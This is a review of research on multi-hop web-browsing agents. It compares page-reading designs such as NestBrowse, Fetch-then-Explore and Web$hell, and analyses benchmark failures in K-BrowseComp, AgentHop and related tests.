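The agent got 11 fewer answers right with a weak reader, and only one more with a much larger one. Its 24% with the weak reader is close to the 22.4% that the four-billion-parameter agent scored on the whole of BrowseComp when running both loops. Using a much larger model for the search seems to have helped very little as long as the small model still read the pages. The sample of 100 questions is small, but it doesn't seem to have been harder than the full set, since the larger agent scored 35% on it and 31.6% overall.

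### The comparison with WebSailor-V2

Li and colleagues compare NestBrowse with WebSailor-V2 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent of the same size, also from Alibaba, that can't click or fill in forms. On BrowseComp, NestBrowse scored 31.6% and WebSailor-V2 scored 24.4%.

The 24.4% belongs to an intermediate version of WebSailor-V2 that was trained only by imitation, whereas the finished agent also went through reinforcement learning. The apparent gain may therefore not come from using a browser.

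| Question set | WebSailor-V2, imitation only | NestBrowse | WebSailor-V2, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 24.4% | 31.6% | 35.3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 28.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| GAIA | 66.0% | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| XBench | 61.7% | 75.0% | 73.7% |

The imitation-only version is arguably the fairer comparison, because NestBrowse was also trained without reinforcement learning, and both agents started from the same Qwen3 model and could read 128,000 tokens. But the finished version shows that an agent can reach these scores without clicking on anything.

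The NestBrowse paper lists WebSailor-V2's tools as search and visit, but the WebSailor-V2 paper also describes tools for searching Google Scholar and running Python code. WebSailor-V2's visit tool already extracts text for a stated goal, using a separate Qwen3 model not specially trained for the job, so the comparison isn't between an agent with extraction and one without. NestBrowse's advantage could come from clicking and filling, from training the reader together with the agent, or from its example runs. Both agents learned from SailorFog-QA-V2, but WebSailor-V2 also learned from an earlier version of it and from mathematical and academic questions.

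Li and colleagues don't test NestBrowse without click and fill, so their results don't show how much those two actions help. They illustrate what a browser adds with a GAIA question that requires arithmetic. The agent found an online calculator, typed in the numbers and read off the result, but WebSailor-V2 could have done the same calculation in Python.

These scores date from 2025 and are low by current standards. By August 2026, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had answered 70.5% of a sample of BrowseComp questions.

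### Facts outside the goal

Like any summary, extraction can drop a fact that a later hop needs. The agent writes the goal before reading the page, and extraction leaves out anything unrelated to that goal.

In the example above, the inner loop dropped the year 1483 because it had nothing to do with the princes' father. If the question had also asked when the princes disappeared, a careful agent could have put both facts into the goal. But an agent can't always know in advance which facts it will need. It may read a page about a scientist to check which prize she won, then find ten steps later that someone else won the same prize and that the agent needs their birthplaces to tell them apart. Her birthplace was on the page, but it's no longer in the agent's input.

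The agent can open the page again with a new goal, but this takes another tool call. Knowing which page to reopen is harder, because the agent's notes no longer show that the fact was there.

Goal-directed extraction is still common. *G-ReAct* (2026) uses almost the same prompt as NestBrowse. The page tool in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) also requires a goal, to keep irrelevant text out of later steps. To reduce the risk of losing facts, *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) asks for the main points of the whole page as well as anything relevant to the goal. But it limits the summary to five sentences, so a birthplace would probably still be left out.

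### Keeping the whole page

In *Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead saves each page to disk and decides later what matters. Its `fetch` tool returns only the saved file's name and length, so saving a promising page adds almost no text to the agent's context. The agent can then use `grep` to search one or all of the files for a word or pattern, and `read` to display up to 200 lines around a match.

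If the agent discovers at step 30 that it needs a birthplace, it can search all its saved pages for "born" without having to remember which page mentioned the birthplace.

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of reading pages, with the same search engine throughout, on 200 BrowseComp questions. They ran each combination three times and report the best run.

| How the agent reads pages | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 122B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
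|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 62.0% |
| Visit, returns a passage chosen for a goal | 30.5% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Visit, returns a summary for a goal | 37.5% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Opens one page at a time and searches in it | 42.0% | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| Fetch-then-Explore | 44.5% | 52.5% | 70.5% |

The setup in the summary row is the closest to NestBrowse, but it lacks NestBrowse's training and can't click. Fetch-then-Explore beat this setup by 4.5 to 7 points. Some of that gap may come from the summaries, because the smallest of the three models wrote them for every agent, including the one running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues did this to hold summary quality constant, but NestBrowse's results suggest that a strong agent does worse when a weaker model reads pages for it.

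Fetch-then-Explore's lead over opening one page at a time is only four to nine questions out of 200. Differences that small are hard to trust when the scores are the best of three runs, although Fetch-then-Explore was ahead with all three models.

Agents using Fetch-then-Explore returned to 12–20% of their saved pages after looking at something else, while agents that had to reload a page returned to 3–10%. On WideSearch, where the agent fills in large tables, Fetch-then-Explore agents returned to around 70% of their pages, yet they did no better than agents using the summaries with two of the three models and only slightly better with the third. A second look seems to help more with a question that depends on one obscure fact than with a large table, where a good summary already captures most of what the agent needs.

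NestBrowse has no tool for searching within a page. When Liu and colleagues took the text-search tool `grep` away from the agent running on the smallest model, its score fell from 44.5% to 37.0%. The agent could still page through the saved files, but it had to guess where to look. This suggests that searching within pages helps agents that don't read them in full. It doesn't show that NestBrowse would benefit, because its inner loop reads everything.

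Limiting `grep` to one file at a time lowered the score by five points, or ten of the 200 questions. That drop is surprisingly large, because the full agent had searched all its files at once on only about 15 questions. Liu and colleagues note that the restricted agent also wasted calls on searches that the software refused, and chance may explain some of the remaining drop.

To use a word search, the agent has to guess the page's wording, which goal-directed reading doesn't require. Searching for "father" could miss the sentence that calls the princes "the only sons of King Edward IV", but a model reading to identify their father would probably catch it.

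### Keeping the buttons as well

Fetch-then-Explore saves clean text, which has no working buttons or form fields. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to keep both the text and the controls. When their agent searches the web, the software opens the top results and uses fixed rules rather than a language model to convert each page into *information objects*, which hold content, and *action objects*, which describe something the agent can do. Each object has an address, a value and links to related objects.

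For example, a clothing shop may have a table of sizes in which clicking a cell selects that size. Slightly simplified, the two objects for one cell are:

| Object | Address | What it holds | What it links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | `tables/options.cells:12` | The word "Medium" | The column heading "Size" and the action `A0000` |
| Action | `A0000` | A click that chooses this size | The cell's row and column in the table |

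An agent that searches the saved page for "Medium" gets the cell, its column heading and the address of the action. It can then have the software execute `A0000` on the live page. If the page changes, the software saves the new version separately and keeps the old one for reading.

The format also handles very long pages. One car-review page had a hidden field of 1,767,349 characters. Web$hell stores such values separately and lets the agent read them in parts.

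Kim and colleagues tested four agents with GPT-5.6 Luna. WebArena-Verified is a version of WebArena with more reliable scoring. The last two columns are averages for both sets of tasks.

| Agent | WebArena-Verified | WebWalkerQA | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore | 26.4% | 63.6% | 27.3 | $0.027 |
| Search, browser and saved files combined | 57.8% | 59.0% | 24.1 | $0.024 |
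| CLI-Anything Browser | 57.5% | 58.8% | 25.6 | $0.044 |
| Web$hell | 67.9% | 67.1% | 15.0 | $0.022 |

Fetch-then-Explore did badly on WebArena-Verified, where agents have to operate forms and menus. Kim and colleagues explain that clean text often leaves out the details an agent needs to operate these controls. But on WebWalkerQA, whose questions require finding one or two pages within a site, it came within four points of Web$hell and beat both of the other agents. Clean text seems to be nearly enough for multi-hop questions that an agent can answer by following links.

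Giving an agent every tool is not a good substitute. Kim and colleagues found that an agent with both clean text and accessibility trees often read the same page in both forms to compare them. On WideSearch, its input per model call was almost four times as long as that of ordinary search agents. Adding saved files shortened the input, but the agent then completed fewer WebArena tasks, because a word search of those files can find the right text without showing the button that belongs to it.

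One task was to find an old article in a news archive. The agent with all the tools combined saw the archive's search form as an unlabelled text box and a button. It repeatedly clicked "load more" instead, until it ran out of turns. Web$hell kept the form's label with its action object, so the agent using Web$hell used the search form and found the article.

### Typed actions instead of clicks

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position: Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, arguing that websites should offer agents functions to call, which they name *web verbs*. Each verb takes named inputs of fixed types, such as text or a number, and returns a structured record. A verb can call the site's own programming interface or run a script that clicks through the page.

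The Google Maps example is `get_direction(source, destination)`, which returns the travel time, distance and route. It runs a script that enters both places, selects driving and reads the result off the page. If the layout changes, somebody repairs the script once, and agents that call `get_direction` don't have to work out the new layout.

Jiang and colleagues asked for hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. If *d*(*h*, *m*) is the distance from hotel *h* to museum *m*, the agent has to calculate

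*D*(*h*) = Σₘ *d*(*h*, *m*)

for each hotel. An agent with verbs wrote a short program with two nested loops, one over the hotels and one over the museums. An agent running on Browser Use entered the museums as stops on a single route and took the length of that route as the total. It clicked everything correctly and answered a different question.

In the other published case, the agent had to furnish a home for $1,000 by choosing one product from each of seven categories to get the highest overall rating. With three candidates per category there are 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, which a program can check almost instantly. The browser agent picked items one at a time until it went over budget, and left some categories empty.

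These cases are weaker evidence for verbs than they appear. The agent with verbs could also write and run programs, and both tasks are easy for a program once the numbers are available. A browser agent that could save prices to a file and run code might have done just as well. Jiang and colleagues report that their prototype completed all 100-plus tasks, on sites for which they had written the verbs themselves. They describe the browser agent's results on only two tasks.

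They answer several objections. One is that better models will make clicking reliable enough. They reply that long sequences of clicks would still leave many intermediate results in the agent's input, where it can lose or confuse them. Another is that verbs will never cover the whole web. They accept this for the near future, but expect that verbs for common operations such as searching and comparing would shorten many tasks, and that agents could fall back on clicking for the rest. A third is that websites have little reason to provide verbs. They reply that outside developers could write the verbs first, as they do with browser extensions.

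For multi-hop questions, a verb that returns a product's name, price and rating in one record would prevent an agent from attaching the price to the wrong product. But it determines what information the agent receives even earlier than goal-directed extraction does. For example, `get_direction` returns only three facts about a journey, so an agent that needs to know whether the route has a toll has to go back to the page.

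## K-BrowseComp: following the wrong entity after finding the evidence

An agent can have all the text it needs and still answer about the wrong person, place or product. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe many such failures in *K-BrowseComp*, a set of 400 questions about Korea that they released in June 2026. People wrote 300 of the questions, and an AI agent wrote the other 100.

The agents in this test sent queries to Perplexity's search service and worked from what it returned. They could not click on a page or type into one, so their errors can't be misclicks. A browser agent could make most of the same errors.

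### Writing and checking the questions

The human-written questions take two forms. In the 160 multi-hop questions, the agent has to find one thing before it can look for the next. One of them starts from question 29 of the Korean-language section of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The agent has to identify the literary work that the exam question discusses and its poet, find the poet's tenth published collection, and give the title of its 13th poem. The answer is "Flowers Rising Upward".

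The other 140 are *parallel-branching* questions, in which several independent conditions together pick out one answer. One example is a question about a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a title of five Korean characters, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times. As with a comparison question, the agent can start anywhere, but a parallel-branching question doesn't name what the agent is looking for.

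Every question needs at least four steps or conditions and has one short answer that won't change over time. The evidence must be text on public web pages. The question writers were Korean speakers who usually started from a fact they had confirmed and worked backwards to a question that would be hard to search for. They could test drafts on a language model but couldn't use one to write the questions. With each question, they submitted the expected route to the answer, the source URLs and the intermediate answers.

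Lee and colleagues then checked every question by hand. When a test model gave a specific answer that differed from the reference, they looked into whether the model's answer could also be right, and revised or removed the question if it could.

The questions are hard for people too. Four native speakers tried 30 of the human-written ones, with an ordinary search engine and half an hour per question, and got one right. GPT-5.5 got 15 of the same 30 right. Most of the human attempts ended without an answer, so the people might have done much better with more time.

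### Scores with ten searches

Each model had one attempt at each question and could search up to ten times. GPT-5.4-mini extracted the final answers and compared them with the reference answers. The last two columns show the average number of searches on the human-written questions. The bottom three models are Korean.

| Model | Human-written questions | AI-written questions | Searches when right | Searches when wrong |
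|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 26% | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | – | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 19% | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 22% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 17% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 15% | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 11% | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 10.3% | 13% | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| A.X-4.0 | 5.3% | 1% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
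| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | 2.3% | 2% | 6.7 | 6.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini has no score on the AI-written questions because Lee and colleagues kept only those that it got wrong.

On the original BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have reported scores of 84.4% and 83.4%. Lee and colleagues call the drop on K-BrowseComp substantial, but it can't all be attributed to the Korean setting, because ten searches is a tight limit. Most of NestBrowse's runs on BrowseComp were still unfinished after about 20 tool calls.

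Some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed runs might have succeeded with more than ten searches. It averaged 9.8 searches on the questions it got wrong, so it must have used all ten on at least four in five of them. Lee and colleagues argue that the limit isn't the main problem, since most models searched more when they failed than when they succeeded. But the limit could also produce this pattern, because an agent will use all ten searches and then fail if a question needs 15.

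The runs themselves are better evidence for their view, because in many of them the model went wrong after finding relevant pages.

### Nine types of failure

From failed runs on the human-written questions, Lee and colleagues drew up nine types of failure. They counted the types only for the AI-written questions, though, and those questions came about in an unusual way. Claude Opus 4.7 received a Korean web page and a type of failure to aim for. It wrote a question about the page without naming it, and revised the question until it passed three checks:

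1. Several web searches did not bring up the answer.
2. A model that had the full page could answer the question.
3. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both failed with search alone.

Of 268 candidates, 100 passed. Claude also labelled why the two models had failed, sometimes with more than one type per question.

| Type | What goes wrong | AI-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The run breaks off or produces no valid answer | Not used |
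| F1 | The first searches go in a useless direction | 1 |
| F2 | The evidence is behind a page structure that the agent can't get through | 14 |
| F3 | The agent fails to connect facts from different sources | 13 |
| F4 | The agent misreads a table, list, ranking or database page | 59 |
| F5 | The agent finds relevant evidence but picks the wrong source or candidate | 6 |
| F6 | The agent fails to resolve a rare name, alias or spelling | 8 |
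| F7 | The agent's answer meets only some of the conditions | 21 |
| F8 | The agent makes an error in dates, counting, ordering or comparison | 13 |

These numbers don't measure how often agents make each type of mistake in general, because Claude was aiming for particular types and starting from a single page probably favoured questions about one cell in a table. Lee and colleagues conclude that F0, F3, F5 and F7 dominate once an agent has found the evidence, but they give no counts for the human-written questions, so that conclusion rests on their reading of the runs.

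The types also overlap. One AI-written question is about the size of a PDF file in the online archive of Korea's polar research institute. The model reached the right part of the archive but answered 1.56 MB, the size of a neighbouring file, instead of 698.85 kB. This counts as a misread page (F4), but the model read the number correctly and attached it to the wrong file. WebArena-Pro's agents made similar mistakes; for example, one emailed Leon Green at the wrong address.

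### "Trapped Heart", from the wrong drama

One human-written question leads from a television drama to its soundtrack and then to the lyrics of a song. The drama is the bridge entity, so the agent should have identified it first. Instead, it started with the clues about the soundtrack and the lyrics, settled on *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and answered with "Trapped Heart", a song from that drama.

| Order | Condition to settle | What the agent did |
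|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which drama fits the description? | Left this open |
| 2 | Which songs are on that drama's soundtrack? | Started here and settled on *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*. **The wrong entity entered at this step.** |
| 3 | Which of those songs fits the clue about the lyrics? | Answered "Trapped Heart", from part four of the wrong soundtrack |

Lee and colleagues call this *candidate capture* and classify it as a combination of F5 and F7. The agent commits to a plausible candidate before checking all the conditions, then searches only for material about that candidate. These searches are unlikely to expose the mistake, because a search for the soundtrack of *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, for example, will return real songs whether or not it is the right drama. The agent ends up with a source for its answer without ever having confirmed the first condition.

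Working backwards from the lyrics may be the quickest way to find the song if they are distinctive. But the agent then has to check that the song's drama fits the description, and here it assumed the drama fit.

The same thing happened with a question about beauty products. The agent had to go from a company to one of its brands, then to a chain of health and beauty shops, and finally to an award-winning product. It first searched for award winners at Olive Young, a Korean chain, which led it to the brands Clio, Goodal and Peripera, and it answered with several of their products. The right answer was a single product from another brand, Abib. Since the question had only one answer, returning several products should have been a sign that a condition was missing.

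### When the question changes subject

Another question starts with a drama and leads to the year an actress won an award, the region where a political attack took place, a university in that region, and that university's school song. The answer is the first phrase of the song's second verse.

The agent made some progress on identifying the drama and the actress but didn't establish the region. It then combined the award, the attack, the university and a cheer song in one broad query. The results included pages about university songs, so it followed those and returned a phrase from the wrong university's song.

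Lee and colleagues call this a *misbound* chain (F3). The agent needed the region to identify the right university. Without it, the agent could choose any university with an easily found song, then complete the last hop correctly on the wrong input. Misreading the first page in a bridge question causes the same problem, except that here the agent skipped a hop rather than getting it wrong.

An agent can also lose track of an entity after finding it, even when it runs on a large model. One question starts from a week when the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk gave away sets of emoticons, and ends with the YouTube channel of the person who created one of them. The first search by K-EXAONE, a Korean model with 236 billion parameters, found the right list of emoticons. But its later queries misspelled the characters' names and garbled their creators' names, and the run ended without confirming a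 link between the emoticon and a channel.

### Conditions that never come together

Parallel-branching questions go wrong in a different way. Suppose that *S*₁ is the set of everything that meets the first condition, *S*₂ the set for the second, and *S*₃ the set for the third. The answer has to be in all three:

*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃

One question describes a K-pop group by its competition history before its debut, its members' nationality, and its albums. The correct answer is Ladies' Code. The agent searched for each clue but applied the results to different artists instead of using them to narrow a single list of candidates. It answered Winner, a group that doesn't meet the album condition.

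This run looks thorough because the agent searched for every clue. Lee and colleagues call the problem *unmerged evidence branches* and classify it as F7. A model that only checks whether it has covered the question could find the problem hard to notice, since there is some evidence for every condition.

The comparison can also fail after the agent has identified the right person. An AI-written question describes a baseball pitcher by his 2022 results and asks on which date in 2026 opposing batters had their highest average against him. The model correctly identified An Woo-jin but answered May 14 instead of May 8. It needed to compare all his 2026 games and had records for only some of them.

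*Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a second Korean benchmark, directly tests how well agents build tables. They have to find every item in a set and fill in a row of facts about each. Scores use F1, which penalises both missing and wrong entries. One result was 92.8 for the items but only 53.7 for complete rows, and more searching did not close the gap.

Much of that gap may come from arithmetic rather than from agents mixing up their facts. If a row has five cells and the agent gets each one right 88% of the time, only about 53% of its rows will be completely right (0.88⁵). *Ko-WideSearch* also reports that agents had the most trouble finding the right value, especially for free-text cells, and usually got dates and names right. So agents may often leave a row incomplete because they never found a fact, rather than because they attached it to the wrong item.

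### Runs that end without a usable answer

Some models found useful pages but didn't turn them into an answer (F0). HyperCLOVA X SEED Think often began with sensible searches, then ended with an uncertain or incomplete response. It searched about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Another Korean model, Kanana-2, isn't in the table because it completed no runs. It kept writing search commands in a format the software couldn't read.

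A.X-4.0 mostly stopped too soon, a problem the next benchmark, AgentHop, examines in detail. For one question about a historical figure, it put most of the conditions into a single query. It discussed several people from the results, then answered "I don't know" without checking any of them against all the conditions.

Lee and colleagues also measured the gap between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, the average gap was 77 percentage points. The model answered only 2% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must have been at least 75%. GPT-5.5's gap was 32 points. Users therefore can't rely on these models' stated confidence to tell when they have followed the wrong entity.

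### Irrelevant history in a browser agent

K-BrowseComp's agents lost track of entities within ten searches, but a browser agent can accumulate a much longer history. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) tests how a longer history affects an agent. The agent received each page's accessibility tree and a numbered screenshot, and it could click, fill in forms, scroll and search Google. Its tasks were errands on live websites, but they required it to carry information from one part to the next, much as multi-hop questions do.

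Chung and colleagues started with 56 tasks that Claude models had completed before, and split each into two parts. In one, the first part is to find home essentials under $10 on IKEA's website. The second part is to recall the list of affordable home essentials and add its first three items to the favourites. This instruction leaves out IKEA's name and the $10 limit, so the agent has to find them in its history. The experiment then went as follows:

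1. The agent carried out the first part.
2. The software added records of unrelated tasks to the agent's history until it reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each step in these records had a thought, an action, a comment on the result and a web address.
3. The software moved the browser to the last page of the last unrelated task.
4. The agent received the second part.

A task counted as a success only if the agent passed every checkpoint, such as reaching a certain page or clicking a certain button. In a comparison condition, the software added no unrelated tasks.

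Without the extra history, o4-mini succeeded 46.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 44.4%. With 150,000 tokens of history, o4-mini fell to 21.2% and GPT-4.1 to 2.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that o4-mini declined less because it is trained to reason at length before it answers.

The unrelated tasks in between lengthened the history, but they also meant that the agent started on the wrong website and had to work out that it should leave. Part of the fall may therefore come from the misleading starting page. Even without any extra history, the agents failed more than half of the tasks, all of which an agent had completed before, so live websites and chance must also account for many failures.

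Most failed runs reached the step limit. The table gives the share of all runs that ended in each way, across history lengths.

| Model | Stuck in a loop | Ran out of steps without looping | Ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% |

Once an agent was in a loop, it usually stayed there, despite instructions to recognise loops and try something else. Agents that ran out of steps without looping were often exploring the wrong part of a website or the wrong website.

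GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website for the original task in 72% of runs, Claude 3.7 in 48% and o4-mini in 41%. The agent usually carried on with the last unrelated task instead. For example, if it should have been looking for a map of Six Flags Mexico but the latest records were about restaurants on Yelp, it tended to keep looking for restaurants. This is a more extreme version of following the wrong entity, because the agent switches to a whole different task from its history.

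Even after returning to the right website, agents often failed to complete the task. Claude 3.7 completed about 48% of these runs, o4-mini 37% and GPT-4.1 25%. In one case, the agent had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on Carnival's website. It returned to the website but lost track of the route, searched for cruises in general, and ended the run. A similar error on a multi-hop question would be to search for a university song after losing track of the university's region.

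These models are old, and current ones probably handle a history of this length better. The experiment is still useful because it adds the distracting material deliberately, whereas in K-BrowseComp a model may lose track of an entity because the question is hard.

### Summaries, lists of conditions and checks

Chung and colleagues tried one remedy, which they call *implicit RAG*. Before each action, they used a separate prompt solely to have the model summarise the parts of its history relevant to the current task. The software added this summary to the input, and the agent then chose its action as usual. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and gives it to a model. In implicit RAG, the model has to find the relevant text in its own history.

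With 150,000 tokens of history, the summaries improved the results of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Chung and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and success rates stayed low. In one task, the agent had to filter a list of guitar tabs by difficulty. Without a summary, it stayed on a games website and kept trying to open reviews of *Cyberpunk 2077*, which belonged to an unrelated task. With a summary, it received a note that the current page had nothing to do with guitar tabs, returned to the right website and finished the task.

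In a few other runs, the summary was relevant, but the agent continued with the unrelated task anyway, possibly because the summary was added to the long history instead of replacing it. BrowserAgent keeps almost nothing from earlier pages except its notes, so it has less other text to distract it from them.

Lee and colleagues recommend that agents keep better track of their candidates, the conditions and the role of each entity, but they didn't build or test an agent that does this. For the K-pop question, an agent could keep a table with a row for each group and a column for each condition, where an empty cell for Winner's albums would be easy to spot. Chung and colleagues' results suggest that writing down the right information will help somewhat, but that the agent may still fail to act on it.

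Some evidence supports using a separate prompt for checking. WebWalker did somewhat better with a separate critic than as a single agent, but the critic also took over the note-taking, so the checking may account for only part of the gain.

An evaluation step can also repeat the agent's mistake. In one of Chung and colleagues' runs, the agent had to choose tickets for an event in Boston but ended up on the SoundCloud page of a Selena Gomez song that came from an unrelated task. The evaluation step scored the run 10 and marked it as finished because it judged the run on finding information about the song, a task nobody had set.

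## AgentHop: when agents stop searching

An agent that follows the right people and places still has to judge when it has read enough. Suppose a question needs facts from two pages. The agent may answer after reading only one, answer after reading both, keep searching after reading both, or use up its budget without answering. A final score doesn't show which of these happened. For example, running out of budget is scored the same as a wrong answer.

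Huang and colleagues found early stops in 40 of 100 failed GTA runs, but they examined only failures. In *AgentHop*, a benchmark from September 2026, Park, Yoon and colleagues recorded what 19 models did after reaching a page they needed, whether or not they went on to answer correctly.

### Following citations on a budget

AgentHop has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent receives a starting paper, a question and four possible answers. The evidence is in other papers, called targets, which the agent can find by following citations. The agent needs one target for 568 questions and two for the other 443. A target at depth one is in the starting paper's reference list. To find a target at depth two, the agent has to open a bridge paper from that list and look through its references. On average, 311 papers are within two citations of the starting paper.

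The agent has seven tools. Five let it search for papers by keyword, get a paper's title and abstract, get its references, list its sections, and read one section. The other two are `think`, which records a private note, and `submit_answer`, which ends the run. Each tool call uses some of a 30-point allowance. Reading a section uses five points, so an agent can read at most six. A run also ends after 20 turns or 200,000 tokens, and counts as wrong if the agent hasn't submitted an answer by then.

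Park and colleagues produced the three wrong options by having GPT-5.4 attempt each question with the starting paper alone, a neighbouring paper, or no paper. An agent that stops too soon is therefore likely to find an option that fits what it has read.

These agents don't operate a browser, so the results don't cover misclicks or accessibility trees. The findings about how agents judge whether their evidence is complete should still apply, because browser agents have to make the same judgement. The budget applies less well, because reading a page uses five times as much of it as looking at the page's headings, and few browsers impose a difference like that.

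### After the first needed paper

Park and colleagues count a paper as reached once the agent has read any section of it. The early-stop column in the table shows the share of all two-target questions on which the agent reached one target and then stopped searching, calculated from the published counts. The next two columns cover only runs that reached both targets, and the last column covers all 1,011 questions.

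| Model | Accuracy | Stopped after one of two targets | Reached both, then answered | Reached both, then read more | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1% | 4.3% | 49.8% | 47.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 82.5% | 13.1% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 68.4% | 21.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 8.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 34.6% | 4.4% |
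| GLM-5.1 | 69.6% | 10.8% | 43.9% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 56.4% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 77.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 74.3% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.1% | 4.7% | 25.8% | 69.4% | 10.0% |

Park and colleagues conclude that stopping habits follow model families. The GPT models commit to an answer early, while the Claude models and GLM-5.1 usually call `think` before they answer. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemini 3 Flash tend to search too long, and Gemini 3 Pro falls in between.

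The two Gemini models don't fit the family pattern, since one is the most accurate of all 19 models and the other fails to answer almost a third of the questions. The two DeepSeek entries in the full results are similar, but this is limited evidence for the pattern because both are the same model, with its reasoning mode on in one and off in the other.

Calling `think` is also an imperfect sign that a model checked its answer. The GPT models can reason internally without the tool, so they may have thought before giving an answer that looks immediate. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always called `think` before answering, but it still stopped after one target in 37% of the two-target runs where it missed a paper, compared with 35% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus did better overall mainly because it missed a paper less often.

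The budget may explain some of the GPT models' early stops. GPT-5.4 used an average of 26.5 of its 30 points per question, which left too few to read another section. Opus used 19.2, which left enough for two more. When Opus stopped early, it more likely misjudged whether it needed to continue.

Reading on after reaching both papers isn't always wasteful either. The agent isn't told which papers are the targets, and the first section it reads may not contain the answer. DeepSeek-chat reached both papers on 62% of the two-target questions but read a section with the relevant evidence in both on only 51%. Gemini 3 Pro also read more in nearly half of its runs, but correctly answered 97% of the questions on which it reached both papers. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 64% of the questions on which it did so. It kept going until it hit the token limit in 28% of its runs. A larger budget might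 help some of those runs succeed, as a higher step limit did for BrowserAgent.

### The price of an early stop

Agents that stopped early in this test often still answered correctly. GPT-5.3 Codex answered about 85% of the two-target questions correctly, although it reached both papers on only 62% of them. The published figures imply that it chose the right answer in about three quarters of the runs where it missed a paper. The same calculation gives a little under 60% for Gemma 4 31B and under 40% for DeepSeek-chat.

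Some of these answers probably came from memory. Without any tools, GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% of all the questions correctly. One paper may also be enough to rule out the wrong options. Stopping with half the evidence would probably reduce accuracy more on questions that don't list possible answers.

Stopping after reading the wrong paper is riskier. When agents submitted an answer within three actions of reading a paper they didn't need, their accuracy was 21 points lower on average. This resembles the way agents in K-BrowseComp settled on a candidate too soon. Park and colleagues caution that accuracy comparisons like this one don't establish causes, since a hard question could make an agent both read the wrong paper and give up.

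### Distance matters more than number

Park and colleagues give a breakdown by depth and number of targets for three models:

| Model | One target, depth 1 | One target, depth 2 | Two targets, depth 1 | Two targets, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 94.4% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73.3% | 53.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.2% | 56.3% | 72.7% | 70.2% |

With one target, the extra hop lowered accuracy by 16 to 20 points. Adding a second target at depth one lowered it less, by 9 points for GPT-5.3 Codex, 17 for DeepSeek-chat and none for Gemma. A likely reason is that the agent can get the titles of both nearby targets from a single reference list, whereas it must pick the right bridge paper before it can find a distant target. Only 47 questions have two targets at depth two, so the last column is uncertain by roughly 9 to 14 points.

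Search added little to following references. When Park and colleagues took away keyword search, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 79.3%, about three points lower than with all its tools. The small drop fits how they built the questions, since every target lies within two citations of the start. It doesn't show that browser agents should avoid search boxes on the open web.

A model can also score higher overall while searching worse. Qwen3.6 35B scored 38.1%, compared with 32.0% for its predecessor, Qwen3.5 35B, but it reached both papers on only 30% of two-target questions, down from 47%. Its score rose because it answered more accurately once it had the evidence.

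### Questions that have no answer

Every AgentHop question has a correct option, so an agent never does better by declining to answer. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite situation with 889 questions, released in August 2026, that each have a broken link in a chain of two to five steps.

The break has one of three causes: a needed fact is unknown, the question assumes something false, or it leaves out necessary context. The break can come at the end of the chain or in the middle. One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. The agent can work out that this is the Olympics, but nobody knows the host, so the chain breaks at the end. Another question asks for the official language of the 2050 host country. This chain breaks in the middle, and the agent may keep going because there is another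 hop after the break.

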